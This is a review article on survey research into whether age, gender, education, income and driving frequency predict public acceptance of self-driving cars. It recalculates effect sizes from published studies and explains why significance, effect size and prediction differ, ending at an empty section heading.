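# Do age, gender and education predict public acceptance of self-driving cars?

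## What acceptance surveys measure and what it means to predict an answer

A self-driving car performs the whole task of driving, including watching the road, for at least part of a trip. Researchers have surveyed the public about such cars since at least 2014, long before most respondents could ride in one. Most surveys record age and gender, and many also record education, income or mileage, to find out which kinds of people are readier to accept the technology. Acceptance here means a favourable attitude to self-driving cars or a stated willingness to use them. The results conflict, especially on age. Some of the conflict probably reflects real differences in opinion between places and years, but much of it comes from differences in which vehicle researchers described, which answer they scored and what they meant by "predict".

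### From driver assistance to robotaxis

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart from SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the standard, classes Levels 0 to 2 as driver assistance. At Level 2 the car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person at the wheel is still the driver, even with both feet off the pedals.

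A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam, but can prompt the human driver to take over. A Level 4 car also works only within limits, but nobody has to be ready to take over, and it may have no pedals or steering wheel. Robotaxis, ride-hailing cars that need no human driver in their service area, are Level 4. Level 5 would remove the limits. Strictly, the levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles. According to SAE's summary sheet *Automated Driving*, one car can operate at different levels depending on the feature in use.

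People have had much more exposure to some of these levels than to others. Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 US cities that October. Level 3 cars are much harder to find. BMW offered Level 3 on its 7 Series as a 6,000-euro option, which let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW left the option off the facelifted model because of low demand, although Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, notes that development continues. Mercedes had already shelved its own Level 3 system in favour of driver assistance, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). *L3爆发前夜* (2026), in the Chinese business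 daily 21世纪经济报道, reports that China approved its first two Level 3 models only in December 2025. If a survey doesn't define "self-driving car", respondents might therefore picture a robotaxi, a car that drives itself on motorways or a Tesla whose owner is watching the road, and researchers cannot tell which.

### What respondents agree to

Even when a survey specifies the vehicle, acceptance can mean several things. *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2018) asked an international sample 94 questions about small electric shuttles with no steering wheel. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated, among other things, whether they would enjoy a ride, use a shuttle from the station to their destination, or buy a driverless vehicle. The average for enjoying a ride was 4.90. That is a positive general attitude, but people can expect to enjoy a ride without planning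 to take one, or be happy to ride every day without wanting to own the vehicle.

Surveys also measure comfort, which is a different outcome. The MIT AgeLab, a research group that studies ageing, put two comfort questions to American car owners in 2016 and repeated them in 2017. One asked "what is the maximum level of automation you would be comfortable with?" and offered levels from none to full. The other listed types of feature and let people tick every one that they would be comfortable using. *Consumer Interest in Automation* (Abraham, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) reports the second round and includes a question about willingness to pay, "How much would you consider paying for a car that completely drives itself?" Nearly half of the respondents chose the option that they would never buy one, though some of them might still use a robotaxi. Income also affects how much people would consider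 paying but need not affect how comfortable they are, so richer respondents can look more accepting when asked about price and no different when asked about comfort.

Other researchers measure fear, or the feelings of people outside the car. The American motoring organisation AAA found that 79% of women and 62% of men were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, as reported in Axios' *Women are less trusting of self-driving cars* (2019). The Pew Research Center asked separately whether people wanted to ride in a driverless vehicle and how comfortable they were with sharing the road with one. The second question also applies to people who never intend to ride in one, such as some cyclists, and 27% of men and 15% of women answered that they were very or extremely comfortable.

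These survey answers are all about a future event. Post, Veldstra and Ünal (2021), in *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles*, would reserve "acceptance" for the attitudes and behaviour of people who have experienced the technology, and call everything before that "acceptability". By their definition, most of the literature is about acceptability, though few researchers keep to the distinction. For actual use, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the regulator's figure of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. This is hard evidence that people ride, but the total counts a daily commuter many times and isn't broken down by age or gender.

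### Difference, size and prediction

When researchers write that gender predicts acceptance, they may mean only that men and women differ, that the difference is large, or that someone who knew a stranger's gender could guess the stranger's answer. A difference can be easy to detect and still be almost no help in guessing one person's answer.

A significance test checks whether a difference between groups is bigger than chance in the choice of respondents would readily produce. The result depends heavily on the number of respondents. Nordhoff and colleagues calculate that with 400 respondents and no true association, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation runs from −0.13 to 0.13. With 10,000 respondents, a correlation of 0.02 passes the usual 5% threshold. "Significant" therefore means detectable, and nearly any difference is detectable in a big enough survey.

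Size needs its own measures. The correlation, r, expresses the strength of a straight-line association on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that two measures have in common. An r of 0.10, roughly what Nordhoff and colleagues expected for demographic traits before they began, comes to 1%. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual yardstick of how widely individuals scatter. If men average 4.1 and women 3.9 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.2. For two groups of equal size the measures convert into each other:

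r = d / √(d² + 4)

A d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if men and women did not differ.

Most studies fit a model with several predictors at once. A standardised coefficient, or beta, is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation increase in one predictor while the others stay fixed. R squared is the share of the variance in the outcome that all the predictors together account for, so a model can have a high R squared even if age and gender contribute almost nothing.

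Holding other variables fixed also changes the question. An adjusted association compares men and women who are alike on the other variables in the model, whereas a raw association compares all the men and women in the sample. In *Shifting Perceptions and Emotional Responses to Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulated Experiences*, Tapia, Sánchez-Borda and colleagues (2023) gave 58 drivers in Spain a 12-minute simulated ride, then compared women's and men's ratings with self-rated driving skill held fixed. The women still reported less comfort, so in that small sample a difference in self-rated skill did not account for the gap.

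Adjusting for another variable can mislead when that variable is part of the explanation. In mediation, a trait influences acceptance through another variable. Post and colleagues review work by Hohenberger, Spörrle and Welpe in which women anticipated more anxiety and less pleasure from automated driving than men, and these emotions partly explained the gap in willingness to use it. Holding anxiety fixed in a model will shrink the coefficient for gender, even though the actual gap in willingness is unchanged. In moderation, the strength of the relationship between a predictor and acceptance differs between groups. For example, ease with technology might matter a great deal to older people's willingness but hardly at all to young people's.

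### Fifty-three per cent of men, 40% of women

In their review of earlier work, Tapia and colleagues write that 53% of men were comfortable with giving an autonomous vehicle full control, against 40% of women. Suppose that this is right, and take 100 men and 100 women. Then 93 people out of 200 are comfortable, or 46.5%. For two variables with two values each, the correlation is the gap between the groups, times the standard deviation of gender, divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

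r = (0.53 − 0.40) × √(0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.465 × 0.535) ≈ 0.13

The square of that is 0.017, so gender and comfort share less than 2% of their variance.

The best way to guess each person's answer from their gender is to guess "comfortable" for every man and "not comfortable" for every woman. This is right for 53 men and 60 women, or 113 of the 200 people (56.5%). Ignoring gender and guessing "not comfortable" for everyone is right for 107 people (53.5%), six fewer.

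A transport authority, though, doesn't need to predict any individual's answer. In a city with half a million men and half a million women, the same percentages mean 265,000 comfortable men and 200,000 comfortable women. If the authority replaced a night bus with robotaxis, 60% of women would be uncomfortable using the service, against 47% of men. A company that advertised only to men would reach 53 receptive people per hundred instead of 46.5, or 14% more for the same money. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in totals like these, but the 13-point gap between men and women remains. Such planners do need a gap that lasts. The AgeLab's gap in comfort with full automation between people aged 25 to 34 and people aged 75 and over was 27 points in 2016 and 10 points in 2017, although the researchers recruited the two samples somewhat differently.

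The percentages describe something else. Tapia and colleagues credit them to *Autonomous Vehicles and Alternatives to Driving* (Abraham, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which reports the AgeLab's 2016 survey of 2,954 American car owners, a convenience sample recruited through online advertisements and web posts. In that survey, 53.3% of men and 40.2% of women said they would be comfortable with features that "periodically take control of driving", which is nearer to a Level 3 car than to a robotaxi. On the ladder question, 30.0% of men and 14.3% of women accepted full autonomy. Axios printed that second pair correctly in 2019 but misreported another answer from the same survey. The researchers used "help driver" as a label for features that assist a driver who stays in control, and Axios took it to mean a "help driver" on board the vehicle.

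The correct figures are 30.0% for men and 14.3% for women, so men are about twice as likely as women to accept full autonomy. With equal groups again, the correlation is about 0.19 and the shared variance is 3.6%, twice as much as before. But most men and most women decline, so the best guess is "no" for everyone, which is right 78% of the time. Although the association is stronger, the gain in correct guesses from knowing gender falls from three percentage points to zero.

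### Why demographics looked promising

Researchers used age and gender as easily measured stand-ins for things that might affect a person's opinion of self-driving cars, such as experience with technology. Younger people have on average grown up with more devices, and models of technology use such as UTAUT2 predict intention from expected usefulness, ease and similar beliefs. Post and colleagues conclude that researchers might do better to measure ease with technology directly and leave out age. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite a review of thirty years of research on attitudes to wind energy, in which demographic variables explained only a small amount of the variance.

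Perceived risk was the usual reason to expect a gender gap. Work reviewed by Post and colleagues found that women worried more about having little control over the vehicle, and men more about who would be liable. Frequent drivers might be expected to be more accepting because they would regain more time now spent in traffic. One Spanish study in the same review also linked more driving to more crashes, and so to seeing automated vehicles as the safer alternative. But frequent drivers who love driving might be less accepting, since they would have the most to give up.

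Older people's mobility needs suggest that they should be among the keenest to use self-driving cars, but their more limited experience with technology suggests the opposite. *Predictors of Attitudes Toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Charness and colleagues, 2018) notes that most older adults eventually stop driving. The US National Council on Aging cites research in which men outlived their driving by about 7 years and women by about 10, so the mobility argument applies especially to older women. Abraham and colleagues described both expectations before reporting that 40.0% of respondents aged 25 to 34 accepted full autonomy, compared with 12.7% of those aged 75 and over. Their result is weaker evidence against the mobility argument than it looks, because they excluded everyone who did not own a car, including most of the older people who had already stopped driving.

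## Age and gender in single-country surveys

Single-country surveys have produced fairly consistent findings on gender but inconsistent ones on age. Men are usually more favourable to self-driving cars than women, though the gap ranges from about half a standard deviation to almost nothing. Younger people are often more favourable than older people, but some researchers have found no relation with age, and a few have found that older people are more favourable.

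### The size of the gender gap

The earliest surveys already found men readier than women to use an automated car. Hohenberger, Spörrle and Welpe (2016), in *How and why do men and women differ in their willingness to…*, cite two: a 2013 survey of 1,000 Germans by the consultancy Ernst & Young and a 2014 study of 421 French respondents by Payre and colleagues. In 2020, Golbabaei and colleagues published a systematic review, *Individual Predictors of Autonomous Vehicle Public Acceptance and Intention to Use*. Most of the studies they reviewed found that men were more interested in the cars, less worried about them and more willing to pay for them, though this agreement doesn't show how big the gap is.

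Charness and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the size of the gender difference in the United States. They recruited a little over 400 people aged 18 to 73 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants watched a short silent video of a self-driving car or read a description of one, then answered 15 questions about their attitudes. The researchers found three sets of questions that people tended to answer alike, which they named concern about the cars, eagerness to adopt them and willingness to give up control of driving. They scored each person on all three, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On concern, women averaged 0.18 and men −0.29, a Cohen's d of about 0.48. The differences in eagerness (0.21) and willingness to give up control (0.26) were about half as large, and the difference in eagerness narrowly missed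 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers then also controlled for whether a person had heard of self-driving cars before the survey and for five personality traits. With these held fixed, women were still more concerned (a beta of 0.17), but gender no longer clearly predicted eagerness (0.06) or willingness to give up control (0.07). People who had already heard of the cars were more willing to give up control (0.20), as were people who were more open to new experiences (0.17), while extraverts were less willing (−0.18). Prior knowledge may partly explain why men and women differed in willingness before these controls were added, though Charness and colleagues did not test this. All nine predictors together explained only 7% to 10% of the variance in each score.

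It is also unclear whether men know more about the technology. *Preferred Sources of Information, Knowledge, and Acceptance of Automated Vehicle Systems* (Greenwood and Baldwin, 2022) surveyed 404 American drivers in 2018, most of them from Mechanical Turk and the rest from a university's pool of psychology students. It asked almost the same question as the MIT AgeLab about the highest level of automation a person would be comfortable with. Men averaged 3.4 on the five-level scale and women 2.9, a d of about 0.37. But men did no better than women on four true-or-false questions about how adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems work.

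Men did, however, think of themselves as more technically sophisticated. Greenwood and Baldwin measured this by describing six fictional characters and asking people to pick the one whose approach to technology was most like their own. The characters ranged from a technology entrepreneur who rides in a driverless car to a plumber who keeps his mobile phone in the glove box for emergencies. Confidence with technology may therefore matter more to the gender gap than knowledge does, although four questions about driver assistance are a limited test of what people know about self-driving cars.

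In a Hungarian survey, men and women also differed more in confidence than in intention. Jászberényi, Ásványi and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic and social differences in autonomous vehicle technology acceptance in Hungary*, collected 949 valid responses in November and December 2019. They started with university students, who passed the questionnaire on to people they knew. Respondents rated statements about fully automated (Level 5) vehicles from 1 to 7. Men expected the vehicles to be easier to use than women did, with averages of 3.92 and 3.33 (d = 0.58). On intention to use or buy one, men averaged 1.99 and women 1.86 (d = 0.14). Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so the typical man and the typical woman in this sample had no such plans. In their discussion, the researchers write that gender affects all five of the attitudes they measured, but their test found no significant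 difference between men and women in worry about privacy.

The largest of these samples, 8,663 people, has some of the smallest gender gaps (Viktor and Kiss, 2025, *Consumer Survey on Self-Driving Technology, Broken Down by Gender*). Men were more willing than women to use a self-driving car (2.65 against 2.50), to buy self-driving features and to spend money on them. All three differences are highly significant, but the largest has a d of only 0.13. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they would trust a self-driving system. Viktor and Kiss single out one safety question on which women had higher expectations, that the system should make passengers safer (3.46 against 3.43), and suggest that women were thinking of children. That difference, a d of about 0.04, is so small that it hardly needs an explanation, and the survey offers no evidence for the one they suggest.

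The table converts the published results into Cohen's d. In every row, men gave the more favourable answers.

| Survey | What respondents rated | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Jászberényi and colleagues, Hungary, 2019 | Expected ease of use | 0.58 |
| Charness and colleagues, US, published 2018 | Concern about the cars | 0.48 |
| Greenwood and Baldwin, US, 2018 | Highest comfortable level of automation | 0.37 |
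| Charness and colleagues | Willingness to give up control | 0.26 |
| Hohenberger and colleagues, Germany, 2014 | Willingness to use such a car today | 0.24 |
| Jászberényi and colleagues | Perceived safety risk | 0.24 |
| Charness and colleagues | Eagerness to adopt | 0.21 |
| Jászberényi and colleagues | Intention to use | 0.14 |
| Viktor and Kiss, published 2025 | Willingness to use | 0.13 |
| Viktor and Kiss | Trust in the system | 0.02 |

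The gaps tend to be wider in how worried or capable people feel than in what they say they would do. This pattern is tentative because there are so few surveys, but it would help explain why researchers who all find men "more accepting" can disagree about whether the difference matters.

Some surveys do not show the usual age and gender differences. In a German survey of 725 people aged 18 to 96 (*Estimated years until the acceptance and adoption of automated vehicles*), 33–40% of women and 33–41% of men would pay nothing extra for an automated vehicle. Golbabaei and colleagues mention surveys in which women were more favourable than men, but note that one had only 32 participants and found a very small difference. In South Korea, Cho and Kim found that women and older people were more positive. The gender gap also reversed in China, India and Turkey when researchers used the same questionnaire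 in many countries.

### Anxiety, pleasure and willingness

Hohenberger and colleagues proposed that men were more willing to use automated cars because men and women feel differently about them. They surveyed people online in Germany from February to November 2014, setting quotas for each combination of age, sex and education to match the German population. The final sample was 1,603 people with an average age of 48.5.

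Every participant read descriptions of three cars. The first could steer and keep its distance, but the driver had to watch the road constantly. The second let the driver look away for short periods until the car asked for help. The third was fully automated. After each description, the researchers asked how frightening such a car would be, how much pleasure driving it would give, and, as a yes-or-no question, whether the participant would be willing to use it today.

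About 48% of the answers to the last question were yes. Women's odds of saying yes were 0.64 times men's, with age, education and the type of car held fixed. With 48% saying yes overall, that odds ratio corresponds to roughly 54% of men and 43% of women saying yes.

To find out how much of the gender gap in willingness was explained by emotions, the researchers estimated how gender related to each emotion and how each emotion related to willingness. Women reported more anxiety than men, by 0.23 standard deviations, and less pleasure, by 0.17. The published figures imply that an extra standard deviation of pleasure multiplied the odds of being willing by roughly seven, whereas an extra standard deviation of anxiety about halved them. Multiplying the two estimates for each emotion gives its indirect effect, the part of the gender gap explained by that emotion. The indirect effect was −0.33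 for pleasure and −0.16 for anxiety, in log odds. So although men and women differed more in anxiety, the difference in pleasure accounted for about twice as much of the gap in willingness.

The share of the gap that the two emotions explain together is harder to estimate. The coefficient for gender fell from −0.45 to −0.29 when the researchers added anxiety and pleasure to the model, which suggests the emotions explain about a third of the gap. But the two indirect effects add up to −0.49, and adding the remaining −0.29 gives a total of −0.78, which suggests a share closer to two thirds. The estimates differ because the model predicts a yes-or-no answer, and in such models adding a strong predictor like pleasure stretches the scale of the coefficients. In an ordinary linear model, the indirect and remaining effects would sum to the original −0.45. Hohenberger and colleagues conclude only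 that emotions partially explain the gap, and their results don't support a more exact estimate.

The gender difference in anxiety narrowed with age. Women were more anxious than men by 0.30 standard deviations at about age 33 (one standard deviation below the average age), 0.22 at the average age, and 0.15 at about 64. The part of the gender gap in willingness explained by anxiety also shrank, from −0.21 to −0.10, while the part explained by pleasure did not change significantly with age. The researchers had expected the anxiety gap to widen with age. They suggest that men go through more serious accidents over a lifetime and become warier, but they had no data on accidents.

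The age result is also the least certain. Each person answered three times, but the confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if the answers had come from 4,809 different people. Three answers from one person carry less information than answers from three people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The overall gender gap is large enough to remain after correcting for this, but the change in anxiety with age might not be.

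A more basic problem is that people reported their feelings and their willingness at almost the same time. Someone who has already decided against automated cars may therefore say that driving one would be no fun. Being comfortable with technology might also increase both pleasure and willingness without either causing the other. The researchers recommend training programmes aimed especially at young women, to reduce their anxiety. The survey gives a reason to try this, but only an experiment could show whether reducing women's anxiety would make them more willing.

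### Counting studies on age

Becker and Axhausen reviewed ten questionnaire studies that had looked at age. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, six of the ten found younger people more accepting. But in one online survey, people aged 36 to 65 had a more positive attitude toward automated vehicles and a stronger intention to use them than people aged 18 to 35. Golbabaei and colleagues describe a similar balance in the later literature, where most studies found younger people more accepting, some found no effect, and a few found older people more accepting.

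Six out of ten surveys could find an effect of age even if age mattered equally in every country, so the count doesn't show that age matters only in some of them. Suppose the true correlation between age and acceptance is −0.10 everywhere, and each research team surveys 400 people. With that sample size, chance differences in who is surveyed typically shift the correlation by about 0.05 (one standard error) either way. The typical result would therefore be two standard errors from zero, almost exactly at the threshold for significance. About half of the teams would report that younger people are more accepting, and the rest would report no effect of age. With 100 respondents each, only about one team in six would find the effect, while with 1,600 nearly all of them would.

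A tally of significant results therefore depends on how many people each team surveyed, as well as on what those people think. It also ignores the size of each difference, so the gender gaps found by Charness and colleagues (0.48 for concern) and by Viktor and Kiss (0.13 for use) would each count as one study in which men were more accepting. To estimate an effect, a reviewer has to collect the size of the difference from every study, including those that found nothing significant, and average them with more weight on the precise ones. The average still means little if one team asked about fear and another about price.

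Reversals are more informative than null results. If the true correlation between age and acceptance were −0.10, a survey of 400 people would almost never find a significant positive correlation by chance. When older people are clearly more favourable, the respondents, the vehicle or the question probably differed from those in other surveys.

### Younger people ahead, or no difference

In the Hungarian survey, older respondents tended to have less intention to use a self-driving car (correlation with age −0.14) and to expect it to be harder to use (−0.27). They also tended to dislike risk more (0.22), but they saw about as much danger in the vehicles as younger respondents did (0.01). Age accounts for about 2% of the variance in intention and 7% of the variance in expected ease of use.

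The breakdown by occupation suggests that much of what looks like a gradual effect of age may be a difference between retired people and everyone else. Students averaged 3.66 for ease of use, employees 3.67 and the self-employed 3.60, while retired people averaged 2.24. Intention followed much the same pattern, with 1.97 for students, 1.88 for employees, 2.09 for the self-employed and 1.36 for the retired. The survey included only 62 retired people, recruited through a chain of acquaintances that began with students, so they may not be typical of Hungarian pensioners.

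Charness and colleagues compared people up to 34 with people of 35 and over. The older group was more concerned about the cars (d ≈ 0.25) but did not differ significantly in eagerness or in willingness to give up control. When the researchers controlled for knowledge and personality, age was only borderline significant even for concern. The sample's median age was 34, so the study mostly compares young adults with middle-aged adults, not with old people.

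Greenwood and Baldwin found no significant effect of age on the highest level of automation that drivers would accept. This is weak evidence that age makes no difference, because only 35 of their 404 drivers were 60 or over. A group that small would usually have to differ from the rest by more than a third of a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. In 2016, the AgeLab asked nearly 3,000 respondents almost the same question and found a large age gap.

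Older drivers chose less technically sophisticated characters to describe themselves, even though they did as well as younger drivers on the four knowledge questions. Some may have picked a character of their own age, since the two least sophisticated characters were 67 and 73. Eight of the 35 older drivers chose the 67-year-old, compared with 24 of the other 369, despite an instruction to ignore the characters' ages.

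Age also affected where people would go to learn about driver-assistance systems. The youngest group, aged 18 to 29, were the most likely to rely on social media and friends and family, while drivers aged 60 and over were the least likely to use social media. Men and women did not differ in the sources they preferred, although Greenwood and Baldwin had predicted that women would prefer factual ones. They suggest that acceptance depends more on attitudes and the sources people value than on knowledge. Their age results give little support to the claim about sources, since the age groups used different sources yet accepted similar levels of automation.

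The best-known null result comes from a much larger sample. *Transportation Planning Implications of Automated/Connected Vehicles on Texas Highways* (Williams, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports a statewide web survey that later researchers cite as finding no correlation between age and acceptance or intention to use among 3,097 drivers. Even a correlation of 0.05 would normally be significant with that many people, so a small sample cannot explain the null result.

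Yet *Measures of baseline intent to use automated vehicles* (Sener, Zmud and Williams, 2019), a later paper by members of the same team, reported an age difference in Texas. It used online surveys from Austin in 2015 and from Dallas, Houston and Waco in 2016. All three researchers had worked on the earlier project, and the dates overlap, so the two publications probably share many respondents. This time younger people and men had a stronger intention to use self-driving vehicles, but attitudes, expected performance, perceived safety and social influence were more closely tied to intention than any demographic trait.

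The two results need not contradict each other. Sener and colleagues used a model that held other variables fixed, and they found that people with physical conditions that stopped them from driving were also keener on self-driving cars. Such conditions are more common among older people. If age itself lowers intention to use the cars but these conditions raise it, the two effects could cancel out in a simple comparison of old and young people. The effect of age would then appear only in a comparison of people with the same ability to drive. Whether this happened in Texas is uncertain, but it fits the mobility argument that older people will want the cars most when they can no longer drive.

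### Older people ahead, or a peak in the middle

Zoellick and colleagues (2019) cite conflicting findings on age. Regan and colleagues and Rödel and colleagues found that older people were more trusting and accepting of automated vehicles and willing to pay more for them, but two studies by Bansal and colleagues found that younger people would pay more.

Nordhoff and colleagues found the usual age pattern reversed in a survey of a driverless shuttle in Berlin. Older people were more likely to intend to use driverless vehicles and liked the shuttle's features more, but they rated it as less effective than their existing way of travelling. Golbabaei and colleagues attribute the stronger intention to the experience of riding in the shuttle, which made older people feel they could travel more safely and flexibly. People may also judge a shuttle ride differently from a private car. But people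 who try a shuttle are likely to be more curious than others their age, so the older riders may have been unusual.

If acceptance is highest in middle age, whether it appears to rise or fall with age depends on which ages a researcher compares. The online survey in Becker and Axhausen's review found people of 36 to 65 keener on self-driving cars than people of 18 to 35. That result fits a middle-aged peak, but it fits equally well with acceptance that keeps rising after 65, since the comparison stops there. A single correlation between age and acceptance would not settle the matter either, because it can be near zero when acceptance rises and then falls with age.

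The apparent effect of age can depend on which age groups are compared. In a South Korean government survey of 3,000 people aged 14 to 79, reported by Asia Business Daily in January 2024, 45.1% intended to buy an autonomous vehicle. The share was highest among teenagers (53.2%) and lowest among people in their 70s (34.4%). There was hardly any trend among the other groups: 47.5% of people in their 20s, 44.0% in their 30s, 45.6% in their 40s, 47.2% in their 50s and 42.3% in their 60s. If the seven groups were of similar size, chance could easily explain the small rise from the 30s to the 50s. Comparing people in their 20s with those in their 50s would therefore suggest that age makes no difference, while comparing teenagers with people in their 70s shows a gap of about 19 percentage points.

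## Education, income and driving habits in single-country surveys

Better-educated people are usually more favourable to self-driving cars, but the differences are small and sometimes disappear when researchers control for other traits. Richer people are more willing to buy the cars, though not clearly more optimistic about them. People who drive a lot are keener on self-driving cars in some surveys and less keen in others.

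### The size of the education gap

In *Individual Predictors of Autonomous Vehicle Public Acceptance and Intention to Use*, Golbabaei and colleagues cite several surveys in which better-educated people were more willing to use self-driving cars or pay for them. In another survey they cite, by Zmud and Sener, education made no difference to people's intention to use self-driving cars.

In *Individual Differences and Expectations of Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021) give averages that show how small the gap can be. They surveyed 443 American drivers between July and September 2018, matched to the driving population on age, gender, region and ethnicity. The drivers rated their expectations of a self-driving car's driving, effectiveness and safety from 1 to 7. These ratings do not quite measure acceptance, since someone can expect the cars to work well and still not want one.

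Expectations averaged 3.98 among college-educated drivers, 3.58 among those with some college, and 3.66 among those with a high-school education or less. The college and high-school groups differed by a d of about 0.16. Drivers earning $100,000 or more averaged 4.07 and those earning under $35,000 averaged 3.73 (d ≈ 0.17). Zhang and colleagues report that expectations differed significantly by education but not by income, although the college–high-school gap and the income gap are almost the same size.

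Even the education result is doubtful. The published test statistics and effect sizes imply that each test used about 1,770 observations, or four for every driver. If each driver counted only once, the test statistic for education would fall from 5.2 to about 1.3, far too low to be significant. The differences by age and gender are large enough to remain significant.

Education made more difference when people had to choose a car. In *User preferences regarding autonomous vehicles*, Haboucha, Ishaq and Shiftan (2017) surveyed 721 people in Israel and North America, so the study isn't strictly a single-country survey. In scenarios based on their own commutes, people chose between keeping a regular car, buying a self-driving one and using a shared self-driving one. They kept the regular car in 44% of their choices. The researchers concluded that early adopters would probably be young people,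 students, more educated people and those who spend more time in vehicles.

*Smart Transportation*, a set of lecture slides by Shiftan, gives coefficients for what appears to be the same survey. With age, income, interest in technology and other variables held fixed, each step up in education multiplied the odds of choosing a self-driving option over the regular car by about 1.3 (a coefficient of 0.279). Age mattered more, with odds about 0.75 times those of the comparison group for people labelled "old" and about 0.56 times for the "very old", though the slides don't give the age cutoffs. The 166 people who chose the regular car every time were older, less educated and poorer than the others, and more likely to be women.

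The model on the slides treats the 4,260 choices as independent, although each person made about six. The published model accounts for this, so its estimates may differ.

### What education stands in for

Graduates also tend to earn more, live in cities and use more technology, any of which could explain why they are more favourable. Lavieri, Garikapati and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations in *Modeling Individual Preferences for Ownership and Sharing of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*. They used answers from 1,832 adults in the Puget Sound region of Washington State who took part in a travel survey in 2014 and 2015. Of these adults, 68.5% were not interested in self-driving cars, 7.6% were interested only in sharing one, 8.5% only in owning one, and 15.4% in both.

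Lavieri and colleagues gave each person two lifestyle scores. A "tech-savviness" score reflected smartphone ownership and use of travel apps and GPS. A "green lifestyle" score reflected how often people used public transport and how much they had wanted to live near it, near work and in a walkable area. Education could then affect interest in self-driving cars directly or through these scores.

A degree had no clear direct effect (the coefficient was 0.091, with a t-statistic of 1.40; the usual threshold for significance is about 2). The researchers say education works through lifestyle instead, but several of those links also fall below the threshold. The t-statistic is 1.37 for the link from a degree to tech-savviness, 1.61 to 1.92 for the links from tech-savviness to interest in the cars, and 1.33 for the link from a green lifestyle to interest in sharing.

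There is better evidence that education is linked to interest in self-driving cars through city living. People with graduate degrees had greener lifestyles (t = 4.41), people with greener lifestyles were more likely to live in dense neighbourhoods (t = 13.03), and people in dense neighbourhoods were more interested in sharing a self-driving car (t = 5.05). City living may therefore partly explain any link between education and interest in sharing a self-driving car, but not in owning one, because density did not clearly increase interest in owning.

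The effect of education was small. A graduate degree raised the chance of being interested only in sharing by an estimated 22%, which is only about one and a half percentage points. Being aged 25 to 44 rather than 65 or over more than doubled the chance of being interested in both sharing and owning. Even together, the variables did little to predict individual answers. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.53 to the answer a person actually chose, compared with 0.51 when using only the overall percentages.

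People who had used ride-hailing services such as Uber were more interested in sharing a self-driving car (0.424). People who had used car-sharing services such as Zipcar were less interested in owning one (−0.167), but no more interested in sharing one. Lavieri and colleagues still name car-sharing users among the likely early adopters of shared vehicles in their conclusion, and *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) repeats this in its summary of the study.

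Education can also have effects that cancel each other out. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (Nazari, Noruzoliaee and Mohammadian, 2023) analysed a survey of 3,574 Californians. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements: that they would consider buying a fully self-driving vehicle, and that they were concerned about the safety of such vehicles. They also reported how many miles they had driven in the past year. The researchers fitted three linked equations, for mileage, concern and acceptance.

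Education had no clear direct link to acceptance. People with postgraduate degrees were less concerned about safety (−0.096), and less concerned people were more accepting. But postgraduates also drove more than people with no education beyond high school, and people who drove more were less accepting. Multiplying the published coefficients along each route gives an effect on acceptance of +0.06 through lower concern and −0.09 through higher mileage. A third route adds +0.04, because people who drove more were also less concerned. The total is about +0.02, which is close to zero on a scale where the unexplained differences between people have a standard deviation of 1.

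Income, by contrast, was directly linked to acceptance in California. Compared with middle-income households, those earning under $75,000 were less willing to consider buying a self-driving vehicle (−0.098), and those earning $200,000 or more were more willing (0.155). The question was about buying, so this may reflect only what people can afford. Golbabaei and colleagues likewise cite surveys in which richer people were willing to pay more, and others in which income was unrelated to general acceptance or intention to use.

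None of these models includes a test of what people know about self-driving cars, so they cannot show whether graduates are more favourable because they understand the technology better. One way to find out is to give less educated people more information or experience and see whether their views change. *Creating inclusive mobility systems* (2023) reports an online experiment that tried this with 799 German residents.

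### Why frequent drivers could go either way

Researchers have studied driving habits less often than demographic traits. Of the 124 studies in the review *A multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA)* (2019), 28% examined socio-demographic factors and 15% examined travel behaviour.

Self-driving cars would give frequent drivers back some time, but this makes the cars more appealing only to those who would rather be passengers. McQuate's *Americans Would Rather Drive Themselves to Work* reports a University of Washington survey in which Americans preferred driving themselves to work over having an autonomous vehicle drive them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rödel and co-authors found that frequent drivers preferred driving without assistance, and found assisted cars more challenging and less controllable than other people did.

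Safety concerns could also make people who spend more time on the road either less or more accepting of self-driving cars. They would have more chances to experience a malfunction in one, but they have also had more chances to see what tired or careless human drivers do.

Golbabaei and colleagues cite evidence that people who enjoy driving are less likely to use self-driving cars. They add that even keen drivers might be glad to let the car drive on a congested commute, so enjoyment may matter mainly for other trips. Survey questions about self-driving cars in general would not capture this difference.

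Zhang and colleagues found that people who drove almost every day had higher expectations (3.97) than those who drove less often (3.55). The effect size (d) is about 0.21, but this difference would not be significant either if each driver were counted only once. The researchers also tested each trait separately, so age might explain the gap. Drivers under 55 averaged 1.36 points more than older drivers. If the share of under-55s was 31 percentage points higher among the frequent drivers, age alone would account for the whole difference.

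### Mileage, concern and acceptance together

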